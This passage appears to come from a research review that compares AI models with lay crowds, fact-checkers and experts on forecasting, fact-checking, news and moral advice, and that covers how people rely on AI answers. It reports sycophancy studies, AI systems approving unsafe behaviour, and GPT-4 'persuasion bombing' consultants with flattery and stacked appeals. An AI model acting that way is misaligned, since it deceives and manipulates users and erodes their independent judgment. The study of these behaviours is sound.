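Real crowds can beat models even though people's errors are correlated. On Spiro's 568 questions, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better), while the best of the three models scored 0.161. But Metaculus forecasters are much more skilled than the public, and newer models have beaten the public's median forecast on ForecastBench.

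Models may also have learned some of their shared errors from people. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus forecasters and the models tended to be too high or too low on the same topics (a correlation of 0.87). If this is typical, replacing human judgment with a model's would often repeat an old error rather than add a new one. But the evidence is thin, because the correlation is based on only five topics and disappeared on questions that resolved after the launch.

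### Correcting an error that everyone shares

One advantage of a shared source is that its errors are easier to find and fix. Full Fact's staff found that several chatbots gave Scottish users English rules. Once a few testers find an error like this, the developer can correct the answer for everyone. Correcting the same belief in a million people means reaching each of them, and many won't listen.

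How much this helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the error. If most people get their beliefs about a subject from the same models, fewer of them will have independent reasons to doubt an answer, and those who ask around will find that others agree with it. One company's correction also doesn't fix its competitors' models, which probably make the same error. And updates can introduce new errors, which spread as widely as corrections do.

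Some shared faults are hard to correct because they involve no false statement. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that similarly trained AI systems could lead people to gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways. A fact-checker can catch a wrong date but may not notice that every model left out the same question.

### What would settle the question

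The most useful experiment would randomly assign a representative sample of people to answer the same questions either alone or with the chatbots they normally use. Researchers could then compare how accurate individuals were in each group, how correlated their errors were, and how often the majority was right. If chatbots improved individual answers but made the majority less accurate, that would show that the harm in the copying example occurs in practice. If individuals and the majority both became more accurate, it would be hard to argue that shared errors outweighed the benefits, at least on those questions.

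The experiment would have to include some questions that most people get wrong, with answers established by something other than popular opinion. Otherwise it would hide the public's shared errors, as Kohli's comparison does. Researchers would also need records of how long widespread errors last, in models and among people, and how many people act on them before anyone corrects them.

Spiro looked for the effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than could be explained by both being closer to the truth. With so few questions, though, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed.

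## Models, lay people and experts on contested claims

To show that a model judges disputed claims better than the public, researchers need an answer key. They usually rely on professional fact-checkers or a scientific consensus. They can't use the public's majority view, because then the majority would always be right. A finding that a model beats ordinary people on vaccine safety therefore means that the model agrees with experts more often than ordinary people do.

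Experts also make mistakes. Suppose fact-checkers get 90 of 100 yes-or-no claims right, and a test uses their answers as the key. A model that is right about all 100 claims will score 90%, while a model that gives the same answers as the fact-checkers, including their ten mistakes, will score 100%. The test can show that a model is closer to the experts than the public is, but it can't show that the model is better than the experts.

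This also limits whom the result should persuade. People who trust fact-checkers have a good reason to use a model that usually agrees with them, especially on claims that no fact-checker has covered. That reason doesn't apply to the many people who think fact-checkers are biased. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, held that view.

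Experts can provide an answer key only for claims they have largely settled. Where experts disagree, researchers can check whether a model reports the main positions and the level of support for each. Where people disagree about values, researchers can check whether the model's facts are correct and its advice is consistent.

### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

Allen and colleagues compared lay people with professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, which gives a human baseline for models. Three fact-checkers researched each article. The lay people were 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of them also saw the publisher's name.

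The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49.3% of the articles, and each gave a different one on 8.7%. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, falling to 0.56 for political articles.

The average rating of 22 laypeople, balanced by party and shown the publisher, had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. But the average of three people is easier to match than one person's ratings, because some of their individual quirks cancel out. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker should correlate with the average of the other three at

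0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

So the crowd probably did slightly worse than one more fact-checker would have, which is still impressive for people who hadn't read the articles.

A crowd of 26 people reading headlines could also sort articles into true and not true, with 82.6% accuracy when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% when they weren't. A typical member would do worse alone, so a model could be better than the average person at spotting false news but less accurate than the crowd.

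### Models marked against fact-checkers

In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) compared models with a lay crowd on 70 political and social statements from 2022, which the crowd had judged in an earlier study. Ten simulated participants, all running on the same small model but with different ages, politics and education, judged each statement. The researchers averaged the ratings and compared the averages with the fact-checkers' verdicts.

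| Crowd | Right on true or false (of 70) | Right on a six-point scale (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 33 |
| People | 62 | 33 |

Costabile and colleagues conclude that the simulated crowds did better than people. However, only Llama had a clear lead, and 70 statements are too few to confirm it. Even if Llama correctly judged all 62 statements that people got right, plus five more, an exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06. The models also had help from people, because they chose their evidence from web pages that participants in the earlier study had found relevant, and they read GPT-4o's summaries of those pages.

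The people in this study agreed with one another much less than the simulated participants did. On the true-or-false version, people scored 0.15 and the simulated participants at least 0.85, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Yet the human crowd was as accurate as Gemma's simulated crowd. Agreement among ten copies of a model is therefore a poor sign of accuracy, as the earlier evidence on correlated errors suggests.

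DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, without human participants, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the claims that belong under each label without applying that label to other claims. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added little, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online.

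Scores rose sharply when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, reaching 0.90 for GPT-4o. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to recognise the right article and copy the answer. This shows that models can usefully pass on fact-checkers' work, but not that they can check claims themselves.

The low scores without the summaries don't show that models were worse than the public. The six-point scale is hard for people too. The lay crowd in Costabile and colleagues' study matched the experts' exact label on only 33 of 70 statements. Some of the distinctions are matters of house style, since a "Pants on Fire" claim differs from a "False" one mainly in also being ridiculous. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false. All 15 models date from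 early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

### Grok's verdicts on X

On the social network X, people often reply to a post by asking Grok, the site's chatbot, whether the post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

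*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports better results for Grok in a later, larger sample from the same research team, covering 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The two samples may not cover the same version of Grok, and the first study found that versions developers can access directly did better than the bot on X.

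Professional fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so many of these posts have no clear verdict, and another fact-checker would probably score about the same as Grok's 57.9%. Grok was therefore not necessarily wrong about the other 42.1%. These figures suggest that Grok was close to fact-checkers, but they don't include ordinary users, so they don't show how far ahead of the public it was.

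The answer can also depend on which chatbot someone asks. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both checked, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Lenz Research, a vendor, ran its own comparison of leading models and also found that their verdicts differed, though they agreed much more often when every model was confident.

Grok has had particular trouble with war news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulties while AI-generated footage of fake strikes and old pictures of other wars were spreading on X. Grok did better in some cases during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), some of Grok's accurate replies cited professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh, which checks claims about Iran and published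 92 reports in under six weeks of the conflict. In such cases, asking Grok is partly the same as asking an expert, because Grok is repeating the expert.

Users can't always tell where a verdict came from, though. Wack and Warren collected nearly 48,000 requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. In a sample the researchers checked, Perplexity agreed with more than four fifths of Grok's true verdicts and just under four fifths of its false ones. However, one model's agreement with another is weaker evidence than a human check.

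### Community Notes

X also lets users write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI models have also been able to propose notes, so the same raters now judge notes from both people and AI models.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes. The researchers compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters scored a note 1 if it was helpful, 0.5 if it was somewhat helpful and 0 if it wasn't. Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes. The difference was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

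Fewer AI notes than human notes passed the threshold for public display (13% against 18%). Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18 on X's helpfulness measure). Having people and AI write notes together has worked less well so far. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that Grok drafted and then revised using raters' suggestions. The feedback improved the notes, but they reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI alone, partly because too few people took part.

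A note that people find more helpful isn't necessarily more accurate. Raters in Li and Bakker's study preferred the AI notes to the human ones, and were more likely to praise their sources and less likely to call them biased. But among raters who had some criticism of a note, 24.0% marked the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% the human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

AI notes did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Critics also marked them as unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Some errors were about dates. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a bot's note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston protest to 2017. The raters never approved the note, but screenshots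 of it spread and a US senator repeated the claim. The raters also rejected notes by other bots that implied Donald Trump was no longer president.

X's own AI writer depends even more on what raters like. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes rated helpful. Its developers trained one of its models on what people had previously found helpful, and the writer deletes notes with poor early ratings. Its success rate therefore shows that it has learned to satisfy a politically mixed crowd, which is harder than pleasing one side and probably goes along with accuracy much of the time. A study Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study was published in 2024,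 before AI writers joined.

Community Notes is also a poor baseline for many of the questions that people ask Grok, because it has no public verdict to compare with Grok's. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts people asked about had no note, and only 3.3% had one on display. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, but Community Notes never publicly displays a note saying that a post is accurate.

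If people rely on Grok instead of writing notes, the crowd may shrink further. Indicator describes a working paper that found requests, notes, ratings and contributors fell relative to the earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. AI writers have since increased the supply of notes, but people still need to rate the notes.

### The audit of news answers

The best-known audit of AI on current affairs, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), had no human baseline. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters, working in 14 languages, evaluated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and the 30 main questions came from real audiences. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

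The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing or missing context as well as inaccurate ones. Poor sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim, was the most common significant problem, found in 31% of answers. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

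The result also depends on the questions. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, which was still changing. The figure was only 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The same assistants would have had a much lower overall rate on a test with more questions like the World Cup one.

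The audit doesn't show whether an ordinary person would have done better. People answering from memory would give few sources, so they could fail on sourcing nearly every time, and many wouldn't know the death toll. People with ten minutes and a search engine might do quite well, partly by reading the same broadcasters' articles. Either group could be called the average person, and the assistants might do better than one but worse than the other.

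A news article is probably the more relevant comparison, since readers can go to a broadcaster's website instead of asking an AI assistant. To make the comparison, journalists could mark short human-written answers and AI answers by the same criteria, without knowing which was which. Blind marking would help to rule out bias, since broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences. The test would also show how often the markers find a significant issue in professional work.

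The error rate is useful even without a human baseline. If one answer in five has a significant accuracy problem, readers should check important claims, even if ordinary people would have made more errors. The rate can also be tracked over time. The BBC's own share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one, and the assistants have changed a great deal since. More recent audits point to a different weakness. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgment, which can make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

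### When experts disagree

Agreement with experts is a misleading score when the experts are split. Suppose 60% of researchers think a reported association is real and 40% don't. Two researchers picked at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority view will agree with a random researcher 60% of the time, so it appears to do better than the researchers. But people who ask it won't learn from its answer that 40% of researchers disagree.

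A better answer would explain how and why specialists disagree. Researchers could ask models and members of the public what share of specialists hold each view, then check their estimates against expert surveys. This would replace the disputed claim with one of Goldman's secondary questions. The average person may do badly on this test, since many people have no idea what specialists think. A model could therefore have a large and useful lead, and researchers could measure it without deciding which specialists are right.

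Existing studies measure this only indirectly. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the posts it answered and declined to judge only 2.1%. Mixed verdicts would be helpful if they fell on claims that experts dispute. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because Perplexity checked a sample of the claims given mixed verdicts and rated 100 of the 167 it could settle as simply accurate.

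The EBU and BBC's markers assessed whether answers gave enough context, including relevant points of view, and whether the assistants separated opinion from fact. Questions that needed this, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator or whether climate change is getting better, were among the six that most often led to significant issues. Not all of these are disputes among experts. Scientists largely agree about the direction of climate change, so presenting it as an open debate would overstate their disagreement.

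### Political slant

A model has a political slant if its errors systematically favour one side. Unequal verdicts alone do not show this. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Fact-checkers and lay crowds had shown the same pattern in earlier research, so the posts themselves may have differed in accuracy. It would be better evidence of slant if a model rejected 15% of accurate Republican posts but only 5% of accurate Democratic ones. Measuring those error rates requires first deciding which posts are accurate.

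Distrust of the answer key matters most for contested claims. In Allen and colleagues' study, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers. Democrats may have been better at judging these articles, or the fact-checkers may have shared some of their assumptions. The study can't separate the two explanations. However, the politically balanced crowd agreed with the fact-checkers as well on political news as on other news. This provides some reassurance, because if the fact-checkers had a strong slant that the crowd lacked, agreement would probably be lower on politics.

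Two studies looked at the sources that models use or trust. DeVerna and colleagues found that models with web search mostly cited sites with a liberal audience. They classified each site's audience by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared the site on Twitter, which indicates who reads it but not whether its reporting is wrong. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had models rate news outlets and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess outlets. The models rated some outlets too high or too low depending on the outlet's politics. This is closer to a test of slant, but only if one accepts NewsGuard's ratings.

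Neither result shows that models are more slanted than ordinary people, who often follow their party, as Americans did on Tylenol and autism. A fair comparison would give models, Democrats and Republicans the same claims and score their answers against a key that a politically balanced panel had agreed on in advance. A model could be less partisan than nearly every individual and still lean to one side. In that case, a balanced crowd might do better than the model because its members' biases would partly cancel out.

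### Moral advice

Disputes over values have no answer key set by experts, so researchers sometimes ask people which advice they prefer. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

The result shows that people can find a model's advice at least as good as a well-known ethicist's, but not that the advice was right. When members of the public rate which advice is "correct", their opinions become the standard, so the adviser who comes closer to what they already believe, or expresses it more attractively, wins. An ethicist who defends an unpopular but correct view will lose. Few people would accept this method in medicine, where the diagnosis a patient prefers may be wrong.

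Style can also affect the ratings. Li and Bakker's AI notes were about a third longer than the human ones, and the ChatGPT answers that raters preferred to physicians' replies on Reddit were four times as long. Longer answers may be more thoughtful, but they can also seem so without containing better judgment.

Researchers can test moral advice without agreeing on the right values. They can check its factual claims, ask people on each side of a dispute whether it describes their position fairly, and see whether it stays the same when the question is reworded. In Cheung and colleagues' study, most of the models failed the rewording test and people did not, so ordinary people did better than those models on this measure, even though others might well have preferred the models' advice.

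### Answers that change with the asker

A model can win people's preference by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want or believe. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues of advice about personal conflicts, in which AI systems approved of users' behaviour more often than people did, even when it was unsafe or unethical.

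It also matters which people the model is compared with. A stranger on the internet has little reason to spare anyone's feelings, while a friend may flatter as much as a chatbot does. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticises research on sycophancy for leaving out human judgment. Most experiments ask a model the same question with and without a hint of the user's opinion, then compare only the model's own answers. This can show that the model is inconsistent, but not that it gives in more easily than a person would.

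*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures sycophancy with multiple-choice questions. It keeps only questions that a model gets right, including when the options are swapped, so the model seems able to identify the right answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the model's answer. In all three models tested, the rate was higher when the user stated opinions over several rounds.

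The user's phrasing can affect a model's answer even when the facts are the same. *SWAY* (2026) scored how far models' answers moved with the wording, using stories from people who ask whether they were in the wrong. With strongly committed wording, a Claude Opus model scored 0.505 when the user gave an instruction and 0.003 when the user asked a question. For a Mistral model, the scores were 0.637 and 0.563, so asking a question would have helped much less.

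An answer that depends on the asker is weak evidence because the user might have got it whether or not the claim was true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model calls 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones true when the user gives no opinion. If the user says that they believe the claim, the figures rise to 98% and 70%. For a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, hearing "true" should make the user

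- 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20) ≈ 82% confident if they gave no opinion
- 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.70) ≈ 58% confident if they had said they believed it.

Two people on opposite sides of the Tylenol dispute could each ask this model and come away feeling confirmed, although at most one of them is right. The model might still average a high score on a test with neutral questions, and that score would overstate how much either person had learned.

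Disagreement from the same model is much stronger evidence. It rejects 30% of false claims that the user believes but only 2% of true ones, so a claim it rejects is about 94% likely to be false. This assumes the user has only stated a belief. If they keep arguing until the model changes its answer, the final answer may reflect only their persistence.

A model can have good reason to change its answer when a user adds information. A pregnant woman with a fever should get different advice about painkillers from a pregnant woman without one, and a user who mentions a new study has given the model a reason to reconsider. The change is sycophancy when the user has added only an opinion. Someone who wants to know whether a disputed claim is true can therefore leave out their own view, or start two new conversations and say they believe the claim in one and reject it in the other. If the model agrees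 with them both times, its answers are almost no evidence about whether the claim is true.

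## Experiments on how people use answers from AI

A reliable model improves people's judgment only if they follow it at the right times. Psychologists study this with advice experiments, in which a participant answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and can then revise their own. The revision shows how much weight the participant gave the advice and whether it improved their answer.

Good reliance means following the model when it is more likely to be right than you are, and otherwise keeping your own answer. Researchers disagree about how to score this, and *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) identifies several definitions in use. Some studies count how often people agree with AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Others measure whether people say they trust it more when it is right, or whether they can correctly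 choose between themselves and the AI for a future task.

Scoring decisions by their outcomes can count sensible reliance on AI as over-reliance. A participant who knows only that a model is right 80% of the time and that they themselves are right 60% of the time should follow the model every time. A researcher who scores by outcomes will then record over-reliance on the 20% of questions the model gets wrong. Hullman and colleagues would instead compare each decision with the best response to the information the participant had, which is possible only if researchers provide enough information for a best response to exist. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 provided enough information in at least one condition.

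Outcomes still matter, because a user who follows a wrong answer ends up wrong even if following it was reasonable. But a bad outcome doesn't show whether the user reasoned badly or lacked the information to do better.

### More accurate but more overconfident

After finding that models were far more overconfident than people, Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how the models' answers affected people. They analysed data from 1,161 participants, who each answered ten yes/no questions and could then revise their answers. One group got no advice, another saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third group saw both an answer and the model's stated confidence in it.

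| Group | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% |

Seeing the model's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5.6 points compared with getting no advice, and seeing its confidence as well raised accuracy by about 7 points. But participants' confidence rose even more, so their overconfidence increased by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 points with both. Adding the model's confidence to its answer significantly increased overconfidence, but did not significantly increase accuracy.

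Participants could have done about as well by copying the models, which were right roughly 68% of the time. The models were right about 78% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%, but only about 51% of the time when it was lower. These figures imply that someone who followed the model only when its confidence was above 90%, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have done better, getting about 72% right. Advice that came with 80% to 90% confidence did not make participants more accurate, and it made them about 16 points more overconfident.

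They had little chance of working this out, because the advice included the model's name but not how often the model was right. By Hullman and colleagues' standard, the result is therefore better evidence that the models' confidence misled people than that people reasoned badly.

Among participants with below-median initial confidence, seeing the model's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. More confident participants hardly changed on either measure.

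Sun and colleagues argue that people can end up worse off even though they are right more often. Suppose someone can bet on their answer, winning $1 if right and losing $3 if wrong. The bet is worth taking only if they are more than 75% likely to be right. Before the advice, the average participant in the third group was 68.5% confident and would have declined. Afterwards they were 84.5% confident and would have accepted. But they were right only 69.9% of the time, so they would have lost about 20 cents per bet on average.

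Their own version concerns how much someone invests in a project that pays off only if their answer is right. If p is the true chance of being right, e the investment, π the return on each unit and c(e) the cost, the expected gain is

p × π × e − c(e)

An overconfident person acts as if the chance of success were p + b, where p is the actual chance and b is their overconfidence, and so invests too much. Better advice raises p, which increases the expected return but also leads them to invest even more. If investment responds strongly enough to confidence, the added loss from overinvesting outweighs the benefit, even if b stays the same.

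The experiment didn't measure any such costs, so this shows only that harm is possible. The advice clearly helps in a quiz that pays for right answers, and it can also help when people invest. If π is 1 and the cost is e²/2, the expected gain is (p² − b²)/2, which would have risen from about 0.19 to 0.23 in the third group. Harm is more likely when a modest rise in confidence leads someone to make a large commitment, as in the bet.

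### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw those probabilities.

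Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, someone guessing would give the right one higher confidence 50% of the time. The three models, from OpenAI and Google, had higher internal confidence in the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. This fits the weaker version of Lange's claim about missing signs of failure, since the models' internal confidence was a useful signal of doubt but their explanations conveyed little of it.

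Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors. Openings such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But the participants still didn't answer more questions correctly. Most knew too little about the subjects to improve on the models. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, whereas the model's was right 39% of the time.

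It helps more when the user can look things up. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the user has time to check 20 answers and fix any mistakes.

| How well the user picks answers to check | Right after checking |
|---|---|
| At random | 84 |
| As well as Steyvers and colleagues' participants (59%) | about 86 |
| As well as the best model's internal confidence (78%) | about 90 |
| Perfectly | 100 |

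(The middle rows assume that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.)

A more accurate model that gets 85 questions right would reach only 88 if the user checked at random, so the less accurate model would be more useful to someone who could see how uncertain it was about each answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the similar theoretical point that a model can be very good on average but hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

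People often use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will get others right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples. After seeing a correct answer to an economics problem, for instance, people became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

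Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used it to simulate users who rely on a model only when they are confident enough in it. When users required 50% confidence, GPT-4 matched their expectations best of the eight models tested. When they required 99%, it did worst, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. That gap is small and comes from simulated users, so it is weak evidence that more capable models do harm. But it suggests that GPT-4's extra ability did little to help cautious users, because they couldn't predict where it would fail.

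One reason may be that people expect AI to resemble people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

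### Learning from an assistant's record

People might learn when to trust a model by using it repeatedly. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, an AI assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants relied on it.

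When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so participants had not become more wary of an assistant that was wrong in all four conversations.

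The questions were unusually hard, which may exaggerate the problem. Students who tried them beforehand averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing, so participants' own knowledge did little to help them spot wrong answers. But no ordinary chatbot is wrong every time, and occasional errors should be even harder to notice.

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from an AI and others from another participant, in effect an ordinary person. Those advised by the AI followed it 83% of the time, and those advised by a person did so 65% of the time. A good record also increased reliance on the AI more than on the person.

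Outside the laboratory, people often get no feedback on whether an AI's answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe soon finds out whether it works, but someone who asks whether Tylenol causes autism may never find out whether the answer was correct. People therefore have little chance to learn from a model's mistakes on most contested claims.

### Visible reasoning and perceived authority

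Many models now display their reasoning, or a summary of it, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages people to see a model as an authority. Phrases such as "I initially assumed" make the model seem to think, even though the displayed steps may not reflect how it reached the answer. Lack and colleagues compare users' behaviour to Zagzebski's preemption, in which an authority's view replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence.

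Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and they don't claim that visible reasoning necessarily increases deference, since people know that other people think but don't defer to everyone. They say users probably also need to believe that the model is more competent than they are.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how visible reasoning affects whether people accept answers. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations.

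| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either full reasoning or a two-sided explanation, against 53.8% with no explanation. Full reasoning seems to have helped, because it led people to accept more right answers than they did with no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. These figures support a milder conclusion than the one Palod and colleagues draw, that reasoning is persuasive but not informative and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

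People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw the two-sided explanation, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. The one-sided argument is the most worrying case, because people rated it the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it after the AI had answered.

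Neither paper shows that visible reasoning makes people regard a model as an authority. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answers with and without reasoning, then measuring whether people still use their own evidence when it conflicts with the model's answer.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Challenging a model may not reveal its mistakes either. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick examined 4,339 prompts, including many in which the consultants questioned GPT-4's suggestions.

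GPT-4 responded with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept to its recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Walsh describes 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers, so the 72 are probably a subset of the 244.

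The study provides good evidence of how GPT-4 replied to professionals, but neither account gives the number of consultants who changed their minds or compares them with a group whose model conceded its mistakes. The findings also seem to conflict with research in which models give in too easily, such as Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used short factual questions, while the consultants were questioning a long analysis with no single obvious answer. GPT-4 could also flatter a consultant without changing its recommendation.

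The two results show that arguing with a model is a poor test of its answer, because the model may repeat a mistake or abandon a correct answer. Walsh's article recommends checking facts outside the chat, which avoids both problems. It also recommends using other models as judges, but these may make the same errors as the first.

### Displayed uncertainty, citations and training

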